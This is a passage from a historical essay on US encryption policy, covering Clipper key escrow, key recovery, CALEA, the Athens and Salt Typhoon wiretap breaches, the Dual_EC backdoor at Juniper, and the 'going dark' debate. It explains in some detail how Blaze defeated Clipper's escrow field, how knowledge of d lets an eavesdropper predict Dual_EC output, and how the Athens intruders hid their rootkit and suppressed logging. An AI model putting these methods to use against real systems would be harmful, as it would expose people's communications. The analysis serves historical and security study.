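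NIST eventually wanted the police to be able to decrypt a call within two hours of presenting the certificate. In mid-1994 there was only one prototype machine, and the escrow agents had not yet released any keys for real use.

The police had to choose their targets, since they needed help from two offices for each device. But Froomkin pointed out that once they had the dealer's unit key, they could decrypt every later call on that device, whoever was on the other end. In the email version of the system, the target's key decrypted only outgoing messages. To read the replies, the police might need the key of everyone who had written to the target, and each of those keys would also decrypt all of that person's other outgoing mail. Without asking the escrow agents, anyone with the family key could also read the chip identifiers and so learn which devices were calling each other.

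The system produced detailed audit records, but the government held them. The attorney general's procedures expressly gave no new rights to people whose communications the police intercepted, and Froomkin noted that the government could change the procedures without going to Congress. Clipper would have protected citizens well against almost everyone except the government, which citizens would have had to trust to follow its own rules.

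### Blaze's attack

While most critics asked whether the government could be trusted with the keys, Matt Blaze asked how the chip would stop someone from encrypting without sending a usable access field. After he and a colleague posted a factual summary of an NSA briefing online, the agency invited him to its headquarters, gave him samples of Tessera, a card that brought the same escrow system to email and computer files, and agreed to let him publish his results. The card was easier to study than AT&T's telephone box because he could send data straight to the chip from his computer and observe how it responded.

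Blaze found that the chip rejected an access field if he changed any one of its 128 bits. It also rejected a genuine field from an earlier session, because the checksum depended on the current session key. But the receiving chip did not have the sender's identifier or unit key, so it could check only the checksum and not the parts that the police needed. The checksum was 16 bits long, so a random 128-bit string had one chance in 65,536 (2<sup>16</sup>) of passing.

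To exploit this, a user would choose a session key as usual and then feed random strings to their own card until it accepted one. This would take about 65,536 attempts on average, or about 42 minutes by Denning and Smid's estimate. The user would send the accepted string in place of the real access field, and the recipient's chip would decrypt the message normally. Police who opened the false field would find a meaningless identifier and no usable key.

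The attack defeated the escrow but not the encryption, so it did not help anyone read another person's messages. It was also impractical for telephone calls, because AT&T's box had no connection through which a user could test false fields and timed out if a valid one did not arrive quickly. Email was more vulnerable because the sender could wait, although Denning and Smid expected the finished cards to pause or lock up after too many false fields. A 32-bit checksum would have helped even more, since finding a match at the same speed would have taken more than five years on average. The attack is better evidence of a hurried design than of a flaw in every possible escrow system.

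*The New York Times* put the story at the top of its front page. NIST replied in its June 1994 *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* that government researchers had known a patient user could disable the feature that gave police access, and had accepted this. It added that anyone who wanted to avoid the police would probably do something simpler, such as buy a device without escrow or encrypt the message with another program first. This was true, but it was a more serious objection to Clipper than Blaze's, because a better checksum could not stop people from using something else. A voluntary system could catch only those who did not take the trouble to avoid it. Some criminals would certainly have been that careless, but probably not the foreign spies and well-organised terrorists whom officials most feared.

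Blaze thought that his paper might have hastened Clipper's end but that the plan would have failed anyway. The database of keys would have been a tempting target, and Clipper required people to buy a special chip just as ordinary software was making encryption almost free. AT&T was the only company that built a full product around the chip.

### From key escrow to key recovery

Gore had suggested in 1994 that private companies might hold the keys instead of the government. In 1995 the administration proposed to let companies export software with keys of up to 64 bits if approved escrow agents held copies of the keys. Froomkin described several awkward conditions. A company could not publish its source code, so outside experts could not check it properly. The software had to stop working if anyone altered it, and it had to prevent users from encrypting the same message several times for extra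 strength. It also had to block communication with products that had no escrow. This rule could have spread escrow inside the United States too, just as the export limits had spread weak encryption there.

The existing export limit was meanwhile becoming embarrassing for the administration, which had said that 40-bit encryption was good enough for business. MIT OpenCourseWare's *1995-97* (2005), a history of the dispute written for students, describes how, in August 1995, programmers in Europe used networks of workstations to break the 40-bit encryption in Netscape's export browser in eight days.

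In May 1996 the National Research Council published the study of encryption policy that Congress had ordered. Most members of its panel had security clearances and had heard classified briefings from police and intelligence agencies. They concluded that the secret details were important but did not change the overall argument, so the country could debate the policy in public. This made it harder for officials to say that critics would change their minds if they saw the classified evidence. The panel expected encryption to become widespread whatever the government did, thought that its benefits outweighed its disadvantages, and recommended that no law ban any form of it within the United States. It wanted the government to experiment with escrow but opposed deploying it quickly because nobody yet understood the risks well enough.

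The administration quickly distanced itself from the report. That same month it circulated another plan, which opponents called Clipper III. Online commerce would need certification authorities, organisations that confirm that a public key belongs to a particular person. Under the plan, people who registered a key with such an authority would also deposit a copy of their secret key with an escrow agent. Critics objected that people would then have to accept escrow to have a recognised identity online.

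By that summer "key escrow" had such a bad name that officials began to talk about "key recovery" instead. Bruce McConnell, one of those officials, later told Jarvis and Martin that the officials had marketed it as something everyone would want, because people lose their keys. In October Gore made companies a more attractive offer. For two years they could export 56-bit products after a single government review if they promised to develop key recovery. The licences lasted six months at a time, and a company that failed to show progress could lose its licence. After two years, the limit for products without key recovery would go back to 40 bits. Products with key recovery could be of any strength.

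Eleven companies, including Apple, IBM and Hewlett-Packard, responded by forming the Key Recovery Alliance, and dozens more joined. It is unclear how many of them meant to provide key recovery. The alliance opposed any legal requirement for it, and members usually said they would supply it if customers asked. Jim Bidzos, who ran the company that sold RSA encryption, joined at the start. Less than a year later he wrote in *The New York Times* that key recovery would give the government the keys to everyone's personal and professional lives.

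In September 1997 the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, proposed regulating encryption inside the United States as well. Congress was by then considering bills that ranged from abolishing export controls to banning the domestic sale of products without escrow, but it passed none of them. Work on technical standards was also slow. In November 1998, the final report containing NIST's *Requirements for Key Recovery Products* (1998) still had "XXX" in place of the federal standard's number.

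### The 1997 report on the risks of key recovery

In May 1997 eleven cryptographers and computer scientists, among them Diffie, Rivest and Blaze, criticized these plans in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 1997). The paper examined what it would take to give governments the access they wanted to both stored data and live communications, anywhere in the world and at any hour, within two hours of a request and without the user's knowledge. It left political questions aside and did not assess any particular product.

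They began with the claim that customers needed key recovery anyway. A company does need a way to open its files if the employee with the key leaves, but it can keep a spare key in the office, held by someone who knows the staff. It hardly ever needs to recover the key to a telephone call, because if the key fails, the callers can start again. Nobody needs a spare digital signature key either, since the owner can cancel a lost key and get a new one. A copy would only let someone else forge the owner's signature. Officials did not want signature keys, but some keys were used for both signing and encryption and would have been hard to leave out.

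They also objected to the secrecy. Key recovery creates another way to reach the plaintext, the readable form of a message, and the government wanted to use it without telling the user. In an ordinary business, the owner of a key might notice that someone had asked for it without a good reason, but the government's plans would keep the owner, who had the most to lose, from finding out.

The people who ran the system could also abuse it for money, out of conviction or under blackmail. A national police force might use its access to help its country's companies. Outsiders would have a strong reason to attack wherever the keys were stored. Every encrypted message would also have to include information about where to find its key. Splitting keys between two agents, as Clipper did, makes theft harder, but it at least doubles the agents' costs, and the police still have to reassemble the key somewhere.

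Key recovery would also destroy forward secrecy. With forward secrecy, two telephones create a new key for each call and erase it when the call ends, so nobody can later decrypt a recording of the call, even by stealing the telephones. If the police must be able to decrypt the recording, someone has to keep the key or a means of recovering it, and whatever they keep can be stolen.

"The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption" argued that the size of the system would make these problems worse. There were already more than 800 encryption products and over 17,000 police agencies in the United States alone, and 100 million people were expected to be using the internet by 2000. For each request, a recovery centre would have to verify the officer, the court order, the target and the dates, then find the key, deliver it securely and record what it had done. Staff would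 have only two hours to do this, which would leave little time to investigate anything suspicious. A thief who stole an officer's signature key could use it to send convincing requests for other people's keys.

Finally, key recovery would be expensive. Recovery centres would need trustworthy, well-trained staff day and night. A centre might go bankrupt or be bought by a customer's competitor, but it would still have to be able to decrypt that customer's old messages. It could save money by protecting everyone's keys with one master key, but the theft of that key would expose everyone. Using a separate key for each user would limit the damage but take more work.

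The arguments about scale and cost apply most strongly to the worldwide system the government wanted. A few thousand escrowed telephones in federal offices would have avoided much of the difficulty. The objections about secrecy and forward secrecy apply even to a small system if the police are to read past communications without the user's knowledge. Abelson and colleagues did not estimate how often keys would leak. They excluded political questions, so they did not compare the damage with the crimes that access might help to solve. Jarvis and Martin therefore suspect that the technical objections had little effect on policymakers, who could admit the extra risk and still had to decide whether it was worth taking.

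The report did make it harder for officials to present escrow as a solved problem. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an industry-funded group, had coordinated the work. Jim Dempsey, who was at the center then, said the report stopped the government from telling people "we know what we're doing. Trust us." Several of the report's authors made the case again in 2015, when the dispute revived.

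### Why the policy failed

In September 1998 the government stopped requiring companies to promise key recovery in return for 56-bit export licences. Jarvis and Martin tried to find out why it had given up. They requested 55 interviews and list eleven people who took part in early 2021. The eleven included Denning, Bidzos, Baker and another former NSA official, two members of the Clinton administration, a software lobbyist and several civil liberties advocates. None was a former FBI official or a member of Congress. Jarvis and Martin acknowledged that secrecy laws might have limited what the former officials could say, and that all the interviewees had reputations to defend. The events were also more than twenty years old by then.

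Jarvis and Martin considered four explanations. One was that public knowledge of cryptography had made control hopeless, but the interviewees thought programs like PGP had reached too few people to matter much to policymakers. Another was the lawsuits over source code. McConnell said the papers sent to senior officials and the president never mentioned these cases as relevant to the policy. That may not prove much, because the Justice Department reviewed the papers. Jarvis and Martin suggest it may not have wanted to draw attention to legal problems with a policy its own FBI was promoting.

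A 2003 study had offered a third possible explanation, that the White House withdrew Clipper because it knew that Congress was about to do so. The interviewees gave this little weight. Dempsey remembered small groups of committed members on each side and a large middle that did not claim to understand the issue.

Jarvis and Martin attributed the failure of key escrow to industry opposition. American companies argued that foreign customers would refuse to buy products that the United States government could open. By June 1993, a software trade association had counted 143 foreign encryption products on the market and 133 American ones. Microsoft did much of its lobbying through trade associations, and technology companies also supported civil liberties groups. McConnell called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor", and Denning thought it had played perhaps the largest role.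 William Reinsch, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department, did not believe in a single cause, but he said everyone understood that key escrow could not work if the companies didn't want it to.

The companies' argument became more convincing when other governments declined to join. If several countries had adopted compatible systems, American products would have been less disadvantaged. The Clinton administration took its plan to the OECD, an organisation of 29 mostly rich countries. France supported it, while Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland objected on civil liberties grounds. Britain was sympathetic until Labour came to power in 1997.

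Under the OECD's principles of that year, as summarised by the web standards body W3C, national policies "may allow lawful access" to plaintext or keys, provided that they respected the other principles as far as possible. This wording gave Washington no basis for a common system, but any country could still have adopted escrow, so the privacy advocate Marc Rotenberg seems to have gone too far in calling it an explicit rejection of the American proposal. In October 1997 the European Commission warned more bluntly that people who feared monitoring through key access might prefer to stay in "the anonymous off-line world".

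Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, disagreed with Jarvis and Martin. He thought that the court rulings were the "main driver", along with public anger about privacy, and that industry had little influence. Jarvis and Martin question whether he could have seen much of the lobbying from his job. Rotenberg also thought the rulings mattered, as well as the National Research Council's report and the OECD's principles. Baker believed that privacy groups won because Silicon Valley was on their side, and that they would probably have lost on their own. He also complained that nobody had examined the companies' predictions closely, and said that "Nobody relies on [the] NSA for market studies". The keys for a product sold in Turkey, for instance, could have been stored there, under the control of Turkish courts.

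Industry is the most plausible main cause of key escrow's failure, and citizens kept their access to strong encryption largely because powerful companies wanted to sell it. However, eleven people's memories cannot neatly separate industry's influence from the other causes. Foreign customers were a commercial problem because they did not want the American government to have their keys, so the economic argument depended on the privacy argument. The limits of the government's legal power also mattered. It could buy Clipper telephones and withhold export licences, but without a new law it could not force companies to build escrow into their products or force anyone to buy them.

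It is less clear what the police lost. Denning, one of Clipper's most prominent defenders, told Jarvis and Martin that the FBI had not been having much trouble with encryption. Blaze noted that in 2010 American investigators encountered encryption in only six of 3,194 reported wiretaps, and that it never kept them from the evidence. They could often find the same information unencrypted on somebody's computer. These figures leave out any wiretaps the police did not request because they expected them to fail. Baker thinks the NSA's warnings were right but early. In his 2021 interview, he said that criminals and terrorists were now misusing really strong encryption, and that people were only beginning to feel the consequences.

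## How state surveillance grew after encryption was freed, 1994 to 2024

By early 2000 Americans could publish encryption software and sell it in most of the world. Over the next two decades surveillance mostly became easier, although encryption should have made it harder. Governments had telephone companies build wiretapping into their networks, the NSA secretly weakened some encryption products, and agencies collected readable data from the companies that held it.

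### Wiretaps built into the telephone network

In October 1994, eight months after Clipper became a federal standard, Congress passed the *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1994), known as CALEA. It required telephone companies to ensure that police could carry out court-approved wiretaps on their networks. Police used to tap a call by attaching equipment to the suspect's line, but digital exchanges and services such as call forwarding were making this harder, and the FBI feared that judges would approve wiretaps that nobody could perform.

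The act requires a company to be able to isolate one customer's calls and pass them to the government as they happen. It must also supply information such as the numbers dialled. The wiretap has to be unobtrusive, and the company must protect the privacy of people the order does not cover. The attorney general estimates how many wiretaps the authorities might need to run at once, and companies must have the capacity for that many.

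Congress also limited the act, which does not let officials require a particular design or forbid a company to offer a feature. It exempts "information services", which included email. A telephone company need not decrypt a customer's call unless it supplied the encryption and has the information needed to decrypt it. The FBI got its wiretaps by statute, but companies could still sell encryption they could not break themselves. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, extended the act to broadband providers and some internet telephone services.

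CALEA was a fairly moderate law because the police needed legal authority for each wiretap, so they still had to choose their targets. But anyone else who gained control of the wiretapping equipment could use it just as well, as happened in Greece with similar equipment.

### The Athens phone tapping

On 10 March 2005 the head of Vodafone Greece told the Greek government that someone had been tapping about 100 mobile phones. Their owners included the prime minister and his wife, several ministers, the mayor of Athens, peace activists and an employee of the American embassy. Prevelakis and Spinellis (2007), in *The Athens Affair*, pieced together what had happened, largely from testimony to a parliamentary inquiry.

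Ericsson, which made Vodafone's exchanges, had two pieces of wiretapping software. One copied a call and sent the copy to the police. The other was a management program in which staff entered each court order, so that an auditor could compare the orders with the taps running. Vodafone had not bought the management program, but a general upgrade in early 2003 installed the copying software. Its exchanges could now run taps without the usual record of who had requested them. Greece's decree on lawful interception procedures came into force only on the day the government learned of the taps.

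In August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics, the intruders altered the software of three exchanges while the exchanges were running. They patched 29 of about 1,760 blocks of code and used Ericsson's copying software to send the tapped calls to their own mobile phones. Their program kept the list of targeted numbers in a separate part of the exchange's memory and removed itself from lists of active software. If the intruders typed six spaces after certain commands, the exchange stopped logging what they did. The program worked until January 2005, when they updated it and accidentally stopped some text messages from arriving. Ericsson's engineers investigated the fault and found the list of targeted numbers.

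Vodafone removed the program at once, which probably warned the intruders before the police could trace their phones. It later lost access logs in an upgrade and threw away the visitors' books on the normal schedule. The Greek regulator fined it €76 million. Prevelakis and Spinellis could not say who was responsible. They mentioned theories about insiders and American spies without endorsing any.

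Matt Blaze, who had found the flaw in Clipper, saw the case as evidence that built-in wiretap functions invite abuse. Steven Bellovin, another American security researcher, agreed but put more weight on logs and procedures, according to *A Phone Exchange Rootkit* (Spinellis, 2007). Bellovin's emphasis seems right. The intruders wrote the equivalent of 6,500 lines of difficult code, so they might have managed without Ericsson's help, but their work was much easier because a company had installed wiretap functions without the means to audit them.

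### Salt Typhoon

In October 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* revealed that Chinese hackers, whom investigators call Salt Typhoon, had broken into American telephone companies. A month later the FBI and CISA, the agency that helps protect civilian networks, said the hackers had stolen customers' call records and intercepted the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. The agencies said the hackers had also copied information that police had requested under court orders.

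The Salt Typhoon hackers breached at least nine American providers, including AT&T and Verizon. Defense Aerospace's *FBI Reveals Salt Typhoon's Multi-Year Campaign That Breached Telecom Carriers* reports that the wider campaign reached more than 80 countries. The hackers took metadata about many customers, but call audio and texts from far fewer. Fortune (2024) reported that the FBI contacted the smaller group and left it to the phone companies to tell the rest.

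Susan Landau, a cybersecurity scholar who had long opposed such access, told The Intercept (2024) that the breach was "the inevitable consequence of CALEA". A senior FBI official disputed this, confirming that the hackers had entered the CALEA systems but saying that these were not necessarily their way in. At two companies they had first explored other parts of the network (Nextgov/FCW, *Chinese telecom espionage began with 'much broader' aims, officials say*, 2024). A CISA official said that none of the hackers' methods looked new or highly sophisticated (Axios, *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks*, 2024).

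On this evidence, CALEA probably did not enable the break-in, and telephone companies would have kept call records for billing without it. But the act did add a particularly valuable target, because a foreign intelligence service that can see American wiretap requests can learn which of its own agents are under suspicion. Landau's word "inevitable" goes further than the published facts support, but the FBI's reply doesn't refute her main point that a system built for the police also attracts spies.

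The FBI's own network for managing wiretaps was also vulnerable. The bureau noticed abnormal activity on it in February 2026 and later classed the breach as a "major incident", according to Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a 'Major Incident'* (2026). CPO Magazine reported that the intruders had come through a vendor to a commercial internet provider, and that it was unclear whether they were connected with Salt Typhoon.

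In December 2024, while the hackers were still inside some networks, officials from the FBI and CISA held a press call and recommended encrypted messaging. Techdirt's *FBI Official Reluctantly Touts Encryption Since US Telecom Providers Are Still Compromised* (2024) quotes one of them as saying, "Encryption is your friend". End-to-end encryption would have left the hackers with metadata and unreadable content. The advice was awkward for the FBI, which had spent thirty years asking for access to encrypted messages. Tech Policy Press noted with disappointment that the bureau's policy stayed the same. The two positions are compatible if one believes that a company can hold a key for the police and keep it from China, but the telephone companies had failed to keep China out of their wiretap systems.

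In June 2022, a report commissioned by CISA warned of "major structural vulnerabilities" in American telephone networks, particularly SS7, an old system that phone companies use to route calls and texts to one another. CISA kept the report secret for four years. Senator Ron Wyden said that publishing it would have given Congress time to prevent the Salt Typhoon hacks. But Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, also quoted two former officials who said the hackers had not entered through SS7. One of them said the hackers had used it only for early reconnaissance. Wyden's claim is therefore hard to prove, though the report called for a wider overhaul that might have helped.

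A congressional inquiry found in August 2026 that three Chinese state telephone companies still had equipment in American networks despite years of restrictions. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that one of the companies' networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers. T-Mobile did better than its rivals against Chinese hackers. Its staff searched for months, found the intruders early, and ended the break-in by cutting a cable at a data centre near Seattle, according to *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (SC Media, 2026).

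In September 2026, American telephone companies still had a detailed legal duty to make wiretaps possible, but no comparable set of compulsory rules for keeping intruders out. The FCC had ruled in January 2025 that CALEA itself obliges companies to secure their networks. Privacy groups, including EPIC (2025), supported the ruling, but the FCC withdrew it that November. The main Senate proposal in September 2026 was for voluntary standards (Starks, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*).

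### Secret weakening: Dual_EC

CALEA was a public law, but other surveillance was secret. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of classified documents about programmes the public had known little or nothing about. The NSA was collecting records of most Americans' telephone calls, copying internet traffic from cables, and obtaining messages from internet companies. Its Bullrun programme worked to defeat encryption, partly by influencing commercial products. *The New York Times* reported that one such project cost more than $250 million a year.

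The best-documented example is Dual_EC, a random-number generator designed by the NSA. Encryption keys must be unpredictable. A device usually starts with a secret number and uses a fixed calculation to turn it into a long stream of numbers that look random. Anyone who learns the secret number can do the same calculation and predict the keys.

Dual_EC uses two public constants, P and Q. They are points on an elliptic curve, a set of points for which mathematicians have defined a kind of addition, so that one can also multiply a point by a whole number. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, explain how the generator works and how to break it:

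1. The generator multiplies Q by its current secret number. The result is a point, and the generator outputs 30 of the 32 bytes of that point's first coordinate.
2. It multiplies P by the same secret number. The first coordinate of that point becomes its next secret number.
3. Suppose an eavesdropper knows a number *d* such that P = *d* × Q. They see the 30 bytes of output and try all 65,536 possibilities for the two missing bytes, which gives them a short list of candidates for the point in step 1.
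4. They multiply each candidate by *d*. The right one gives the point in step 2, and therefore the generator's next secret number. They check the candidates against later output and can then predict everything that follows.

Ordinary numbers show why this works. Let Q be 5 and P be 15, so that *d* is 3, and let the secret number be 7. The generator outputs 7 × 5 = 35, and its next secret number is 7 × 15 = 105. Someone who knows that *d* is 3 can multiply 35 by 3 to get 105 without learning the 7.

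With ordinary numbers, anyone could find *d* by dividing 15 by 5. Nobody knows a practical way to do the equivalent with points on the curve. But whoever chooses the constants can pick *d* first and use it to calculate one point from the other, and nobody else can tell from the points that this was done.

In 2006 NIST included Dual_EC, a random number generator, in a standard that recommended two values, P and Q, for use with it. The following year two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that anyone who knew *d*, a secret number relating P to Q, could predict the generator's output. Dual_EC was slow, and the standard offered three alternatives, so there was little technical reason to choose it. Reuters reported in 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million in a deal that made Dual_EC the default in RSA's software. NIST dropped the algorithm after Snowden's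 disclosures, saying that it no longer fully trusted the assumptions behind it. No one has published *d*, and the NSA has declined to discuss the matter, but the leaked memos make deliberate weakening the most likely explanation.

Here the word "backdoor" is hard to dispute. Customers had not chosen the access, no judge had to approve each use, and the victim had no way to detect it. Defenders of such methods would say that the NSA's job is to read foreign communications, which it can't do by asking its targets for permission. They would add that only the holder of *d* could exploit the weakness, so other people's security did not suffer. The NSA calls this idea NOBUS, short for "nobody but us".

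### How an intruder changed the lock at Juniper

Juniper, an American company, sold NetScreen devices to protect corporate networks and create virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt traffic between offices or between an employee and the office. According to Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021), Juniper added Dual_EC in 2008 because the Pentagon made it a condition of some contracts. Some Juniper engineers were uneasy about this.

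Juniper later told customers that, as precautions, it had used its own Q instead of the recommended one and passed the output of Dual_EC through a second generator before anyone could see it. Checkoway and colleagues analyzed the software and found that the second generator never ran, because a counter that controlled it had already reached its final value when the relevant loop began. The 2008 update had also lengthened, from 20 bytes to 32, a random number that the device sent openly at the start of each VPN connection. An eavesdropper needs about 26 bytes to carry out the attack, so the change made a difficult attack practical.

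In 2012 someone broke into Juniper and replaced its Q with a different one. Anyone who knew the *d* for the new Q could record VPN traffic, calculate the device's secret number, predict the key and decrypt many of the connections. Bloomberg attributed the break-in to APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, citing two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document.

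To test the attack, Checkoway and colleagues bought a NetScreen device, installed a Q for which they knew *d*, and recorded three connections set up in different ways. They decrypted each one from its own recorded traffic.

Juniper shipped the intruder's Q for more than three years, until December 2015. Its customers had included the Pentagon and nine of the world's ten largest telecommunications companies. Nobody has publicly identified a victim other than Juniper, which is to be expected because the altered devices' output looked just as random as before. Juniper first restored its old Q, and agreed to remove Dual_EC only after the press covered the researchers' findings.

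Juniper's failure seriously weakens the case for "nobody but us". The usual worry about exceptional access, including in the 1997 report on key recovery, was that someone would steal the keys. The Juniper intruder could get in without stealing any, by changing the constants to ones that matched their own key. Hackers with access to Juniper's source code could have planted some other flaw, but Checkoway and colleagues argue that building a way in from nothing usually takes large changes, which reviewers are more likely to notice than a few altered constants. If the system had been openly declared and outsiders had regularly checked its constants, they might have caught the change, but Dual_EC's usefulness for spying depended on secrecy, which ruled out such checks.

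### Data that companies could read

Snowden's documents also described PRISM, under which the NSA obtained emails, chats and files from Microsoft, Google, Facebook, Apple and others. The companies held the keys and could supply readable messages, so even a perfect random-number generator would not have protected people from the programme. PRISM relied on Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which let the government compel companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each one. The NSA also obtained messages that Americans sent to those foreigners.

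According to a secret court's 2011 opinion, later declassified, the NSA was acquiring more than 250 million internet communications a year under Section 702, about 91 percent of them from the companies and the rest from cables. An official oversight board concluded in 2014 that the programme had been valuable against terrorism. The same board found no case in which the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Targeted access to readable messages thus seems to have helped, while the most indiscriminate programme apparently did not, which partly contradicts both camps. In December 2026 the future of Section 702 was uncertain. Newsroom America's *EPIC Releases CISA Report Confirming Critical Vulnerabilities in U.S. Telecom Networks* (2026) described Congress as scrambling to reinstate it, with a court opinion allowing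 the programme to continue in the meantime.

In 2011, before Snowden's disclosures, Peter Swire, who had worked on encryption policy in the Clinton White House, and Kenesa Ahmad argued that the police were living in a "golden age of surveillance". The police had lost some wiretaps to encryption but gained location data from mobile phones, records of who was in contact with whom, and enormous databases about people's lives. Swire and Ahmad asked whether an agency would prefer its powers of 1990, with calls that were easy to tap and none of the new data, or its powers of 2011, with the new data and some encryption in the way. They thought it would obviously choose 2011.

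Swire and Ahmad's argument is very hard to rebut as a judgement about the state's overall surveillance power. A wiretap covers only a few people and starts only after someone suspects them, while stored records cover nearly everyone and reach back before the crime. The steep fall in the cost of following a suspect also supports the argument. However, a particular case may depend on one encrypted message, and other people's readable messages cannot replace it. Location data can place two suspects in the same car park, but it will not reveal what they agreed to do there. Swire and Ahmad were also writing before phone makers began to encrypt their devices by default. Their argument refutes the claim that the state had become weaker overall, but the state may still have lost some evidence it needed.

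### Did the campaigners win the wrong fight?

Meredith Whittaker, president of the organisation behind the encrypted messaging app Signal, blames part of this growth in surveillance on the 1990s victory over encryption controls. In *AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s*, a speech to security researchers, Whittaker (2024) argued that campaigners had treated the government as the only threat to privacy and otherwise trusted the market. In 1997 the Clinton administration endorsed advertising as the way to pay for the commercial internet and did not limit how companies could watch their users. Two years later it announced the end of most encryption controls. Companies then used encryption where it suited them. They quickly protected card payments, but large email providers never made end-to-end encryption standard.

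Whittaker concluded that the campaigners had traded "privacy for encryption". Governments no longer needed to fight over backdoors in public, because they could quietly ask companies for the data or, in some cases, buy it. She gave the example of a Nebraska mother who went to prison after Meta gave the police unencrypted Facebook messages about her daughter's abortion.

Much of this fits the record. Industry opposition was the most likely main cause of key escrow's defeat, and a company that wanted to sell products abroad had no particular reason to avoid using its customers' data. In terms of consent, citizens escaped a system in which two government offices held their keys but ended up in one where a handful of companies could read their email.

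But Whittaker is too hard on the campaigners. Hughes and Lessig both warned about private companies in the 1990s, and Whittaker herself acknowledges that civil society groups and government advisers objected to commercial surveillance at the time. They lost that argument in Congress and the White House, and it isn't clear how losing the argument about encryption too would have helped. Even if every telephone had contained a Clipper chip, Google could still have sold advertisements based on people's searches.

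She also suggests that the security services may have given up control of encryption because they knew companies would collect the data anyway, though she says she has "no hard proof". Her circumstantial evidence is that Bullrun began in 2000, just after the controls ended. That timing is equally consistent with an agency that had lost a political fight and was looking for another way to read encrypted communications.

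### What encryption did to bulk interception

The strongest reply to Whittaker is that encryption limited what governments could learn from bulk surveillance, even when companies kept the keys. An agency that taps a cable can search all the unencrypted email on it without choosing targets, and neither the users nor the email company will notice. Once the connections are encrypted, the same tap mostly reveals which computers are exchanging data and how much.

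In 2013, Snowden's documents showed that the NSA and its British counterpart were collecting data from the private links between Google's data centres. Google had already encrypted its customers' connections but not these links, so it encrypted them as well. Whittaker concedes that the disclosures also led companies to encrypt far more web traffic, and her own app, Signal, gained users.

There are no public figures for how much encryption hindered the agencies, but the money they spent on defeating it suggests that they found it a real obstacle. An agency that can no longer read the traffic on a cable has to break into a device or network, weaken a product or get the data from the company that holds it. Going to the company is easy for the American government, but it has to specify accounts, and the company's lawyers can count the requests and sometimes challenge them. This gives modest protection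 to a foreigner whose account the NSA has chosen, and much more to the millions of people whose messages it would otherwise have copied incidentally.

The gain was also uneven between states. The United States could compel Google and Microsoft to hand over messages, while a government with no legal hold over either company had mostly relied on the cables that crossed its territory. That government lost more access than the United States did when the traffic on those cables was encrypted.

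## The "going dark" dispute, 2014 to 2020

After Snowden's disclosures, companies encrypted much more traffic but usually kept the keys. From 2014 some of them stopped keeping them. That September Apple released iOS 8, which by default encrypted an iPhone with a key that depended on the owner's passcode, so Apple could no longer extract the data from a locked phone for the police. Google announced a similar change to Android. In April 2016 WhatsApp finished turning on end-to-end encryption for more than a billion users. Unlike PGP, which had been too awkward for most people in the 1990s, WhatsApp encrypted messages without users having to learn anything.

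The FBI called the result "going dark", a phrase that covered both locked phones held as evidence and messages that police could intercept but not read. In *Going Dark*, a speech at the Brookings Institution, FBI director James Comey (2014) asked whether technology, privacy and public safety were on a collision course. FedScoop reported that he said Apple's and Google's announcements had prompted him to speak out.

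### The case for access

Supporters of exceptional access base their case on the warrant. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids only unreasonable searches, so police may search a suspect's bedroom, safe and diary once a judge finds probable cause. In a 2018 *Wired* article republished by Columbia Engineering, Christopher Wray, Comey's successor, rejected the idea of a place "utterly beyond reach" of any lawful authority. Rod Rosenstein, the deputy attorney general, said that "warrant-proof encryption" put privacy above public safety and so upset the constitutional balance.

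A phone that automatically encrypts its data protects even careless murderers, whom police used to catch with warrants. Critics can answer that a warrant never guaranteed readable evidence, because people could always burn letters or talk in an open field. But those precautions took effort, and many criminals did not take them.

Some evidence exists only on a device or in a message. Comey imagined a parent asking why the police could not say whom a missing daughter had been texting, even though they had her phone. In a child-abuse case, the only copies of the images may be on the suspect's phone. Attorney General William Barr said in 2019 that terrorists and drug cartels switched to encrypted apps mid-conversation (PBS, *U.S. attorney general says encryption on digital devices creates security risk*, 2019). Metadata might show that two suspects kept talking, but not what they said.

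The last argument is about who should set the limits of a police search. Comey called Apple and Google "good folks responding to a market imperative", but nobody had elected them to set those limits. He wanted a "front door", meaning access under clear law and court orders. President Obama said in March 2016 that nobody could take "an absolutist view". He warned that if the technology companies refused to compromise, Congress would pass something "sloppy and rushed" after the next disaster.

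This is a good argument for letting legislatures decide, but Congress had already decided part of the question. CALEA, the 1994 wiretap law, expressly let telephone companies sell encryption they could not break. Congress could have changed that rule or extended it to phone makers at any time, but the FBI had not persuaded it to.

### How often encryption stops the police

The FBI had little data to support its warnings. Amy Hess, who ran its science and technology branch, admitted in 2015 that it had done "a really bad job collecting empirical data", according to The Intercept's *FBI Keeps Telling Purely Theoretical Encryption Horror Stories* (2015).

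In January 2018 Wray said the FBI had been unable to open 7,775 devices in the previous financial year, although it had the legal authority to search them. Four months later the bureau admitted that the figure was wrong. WLRN (2018) reported that since April 2016 the FBI had drawn on three databases and counted some phones more than once. Meyer (2018) cited a *Washington Post* report that the real number was between 1,000 and 2,000, and ABA Journal's *FBI overestimated the number of encrypted phones* mentioned an internal estimate of about 1,200. Wray's figure was therefore probably four to eight times the real number. Officials added footnotes to their old speeches, but the Justice Department had not published a corrected count by July 2019, according to Techdirt's *William Barr Turns Up The Heat On The DOJ's Anti-Encryption Rhetoric*.

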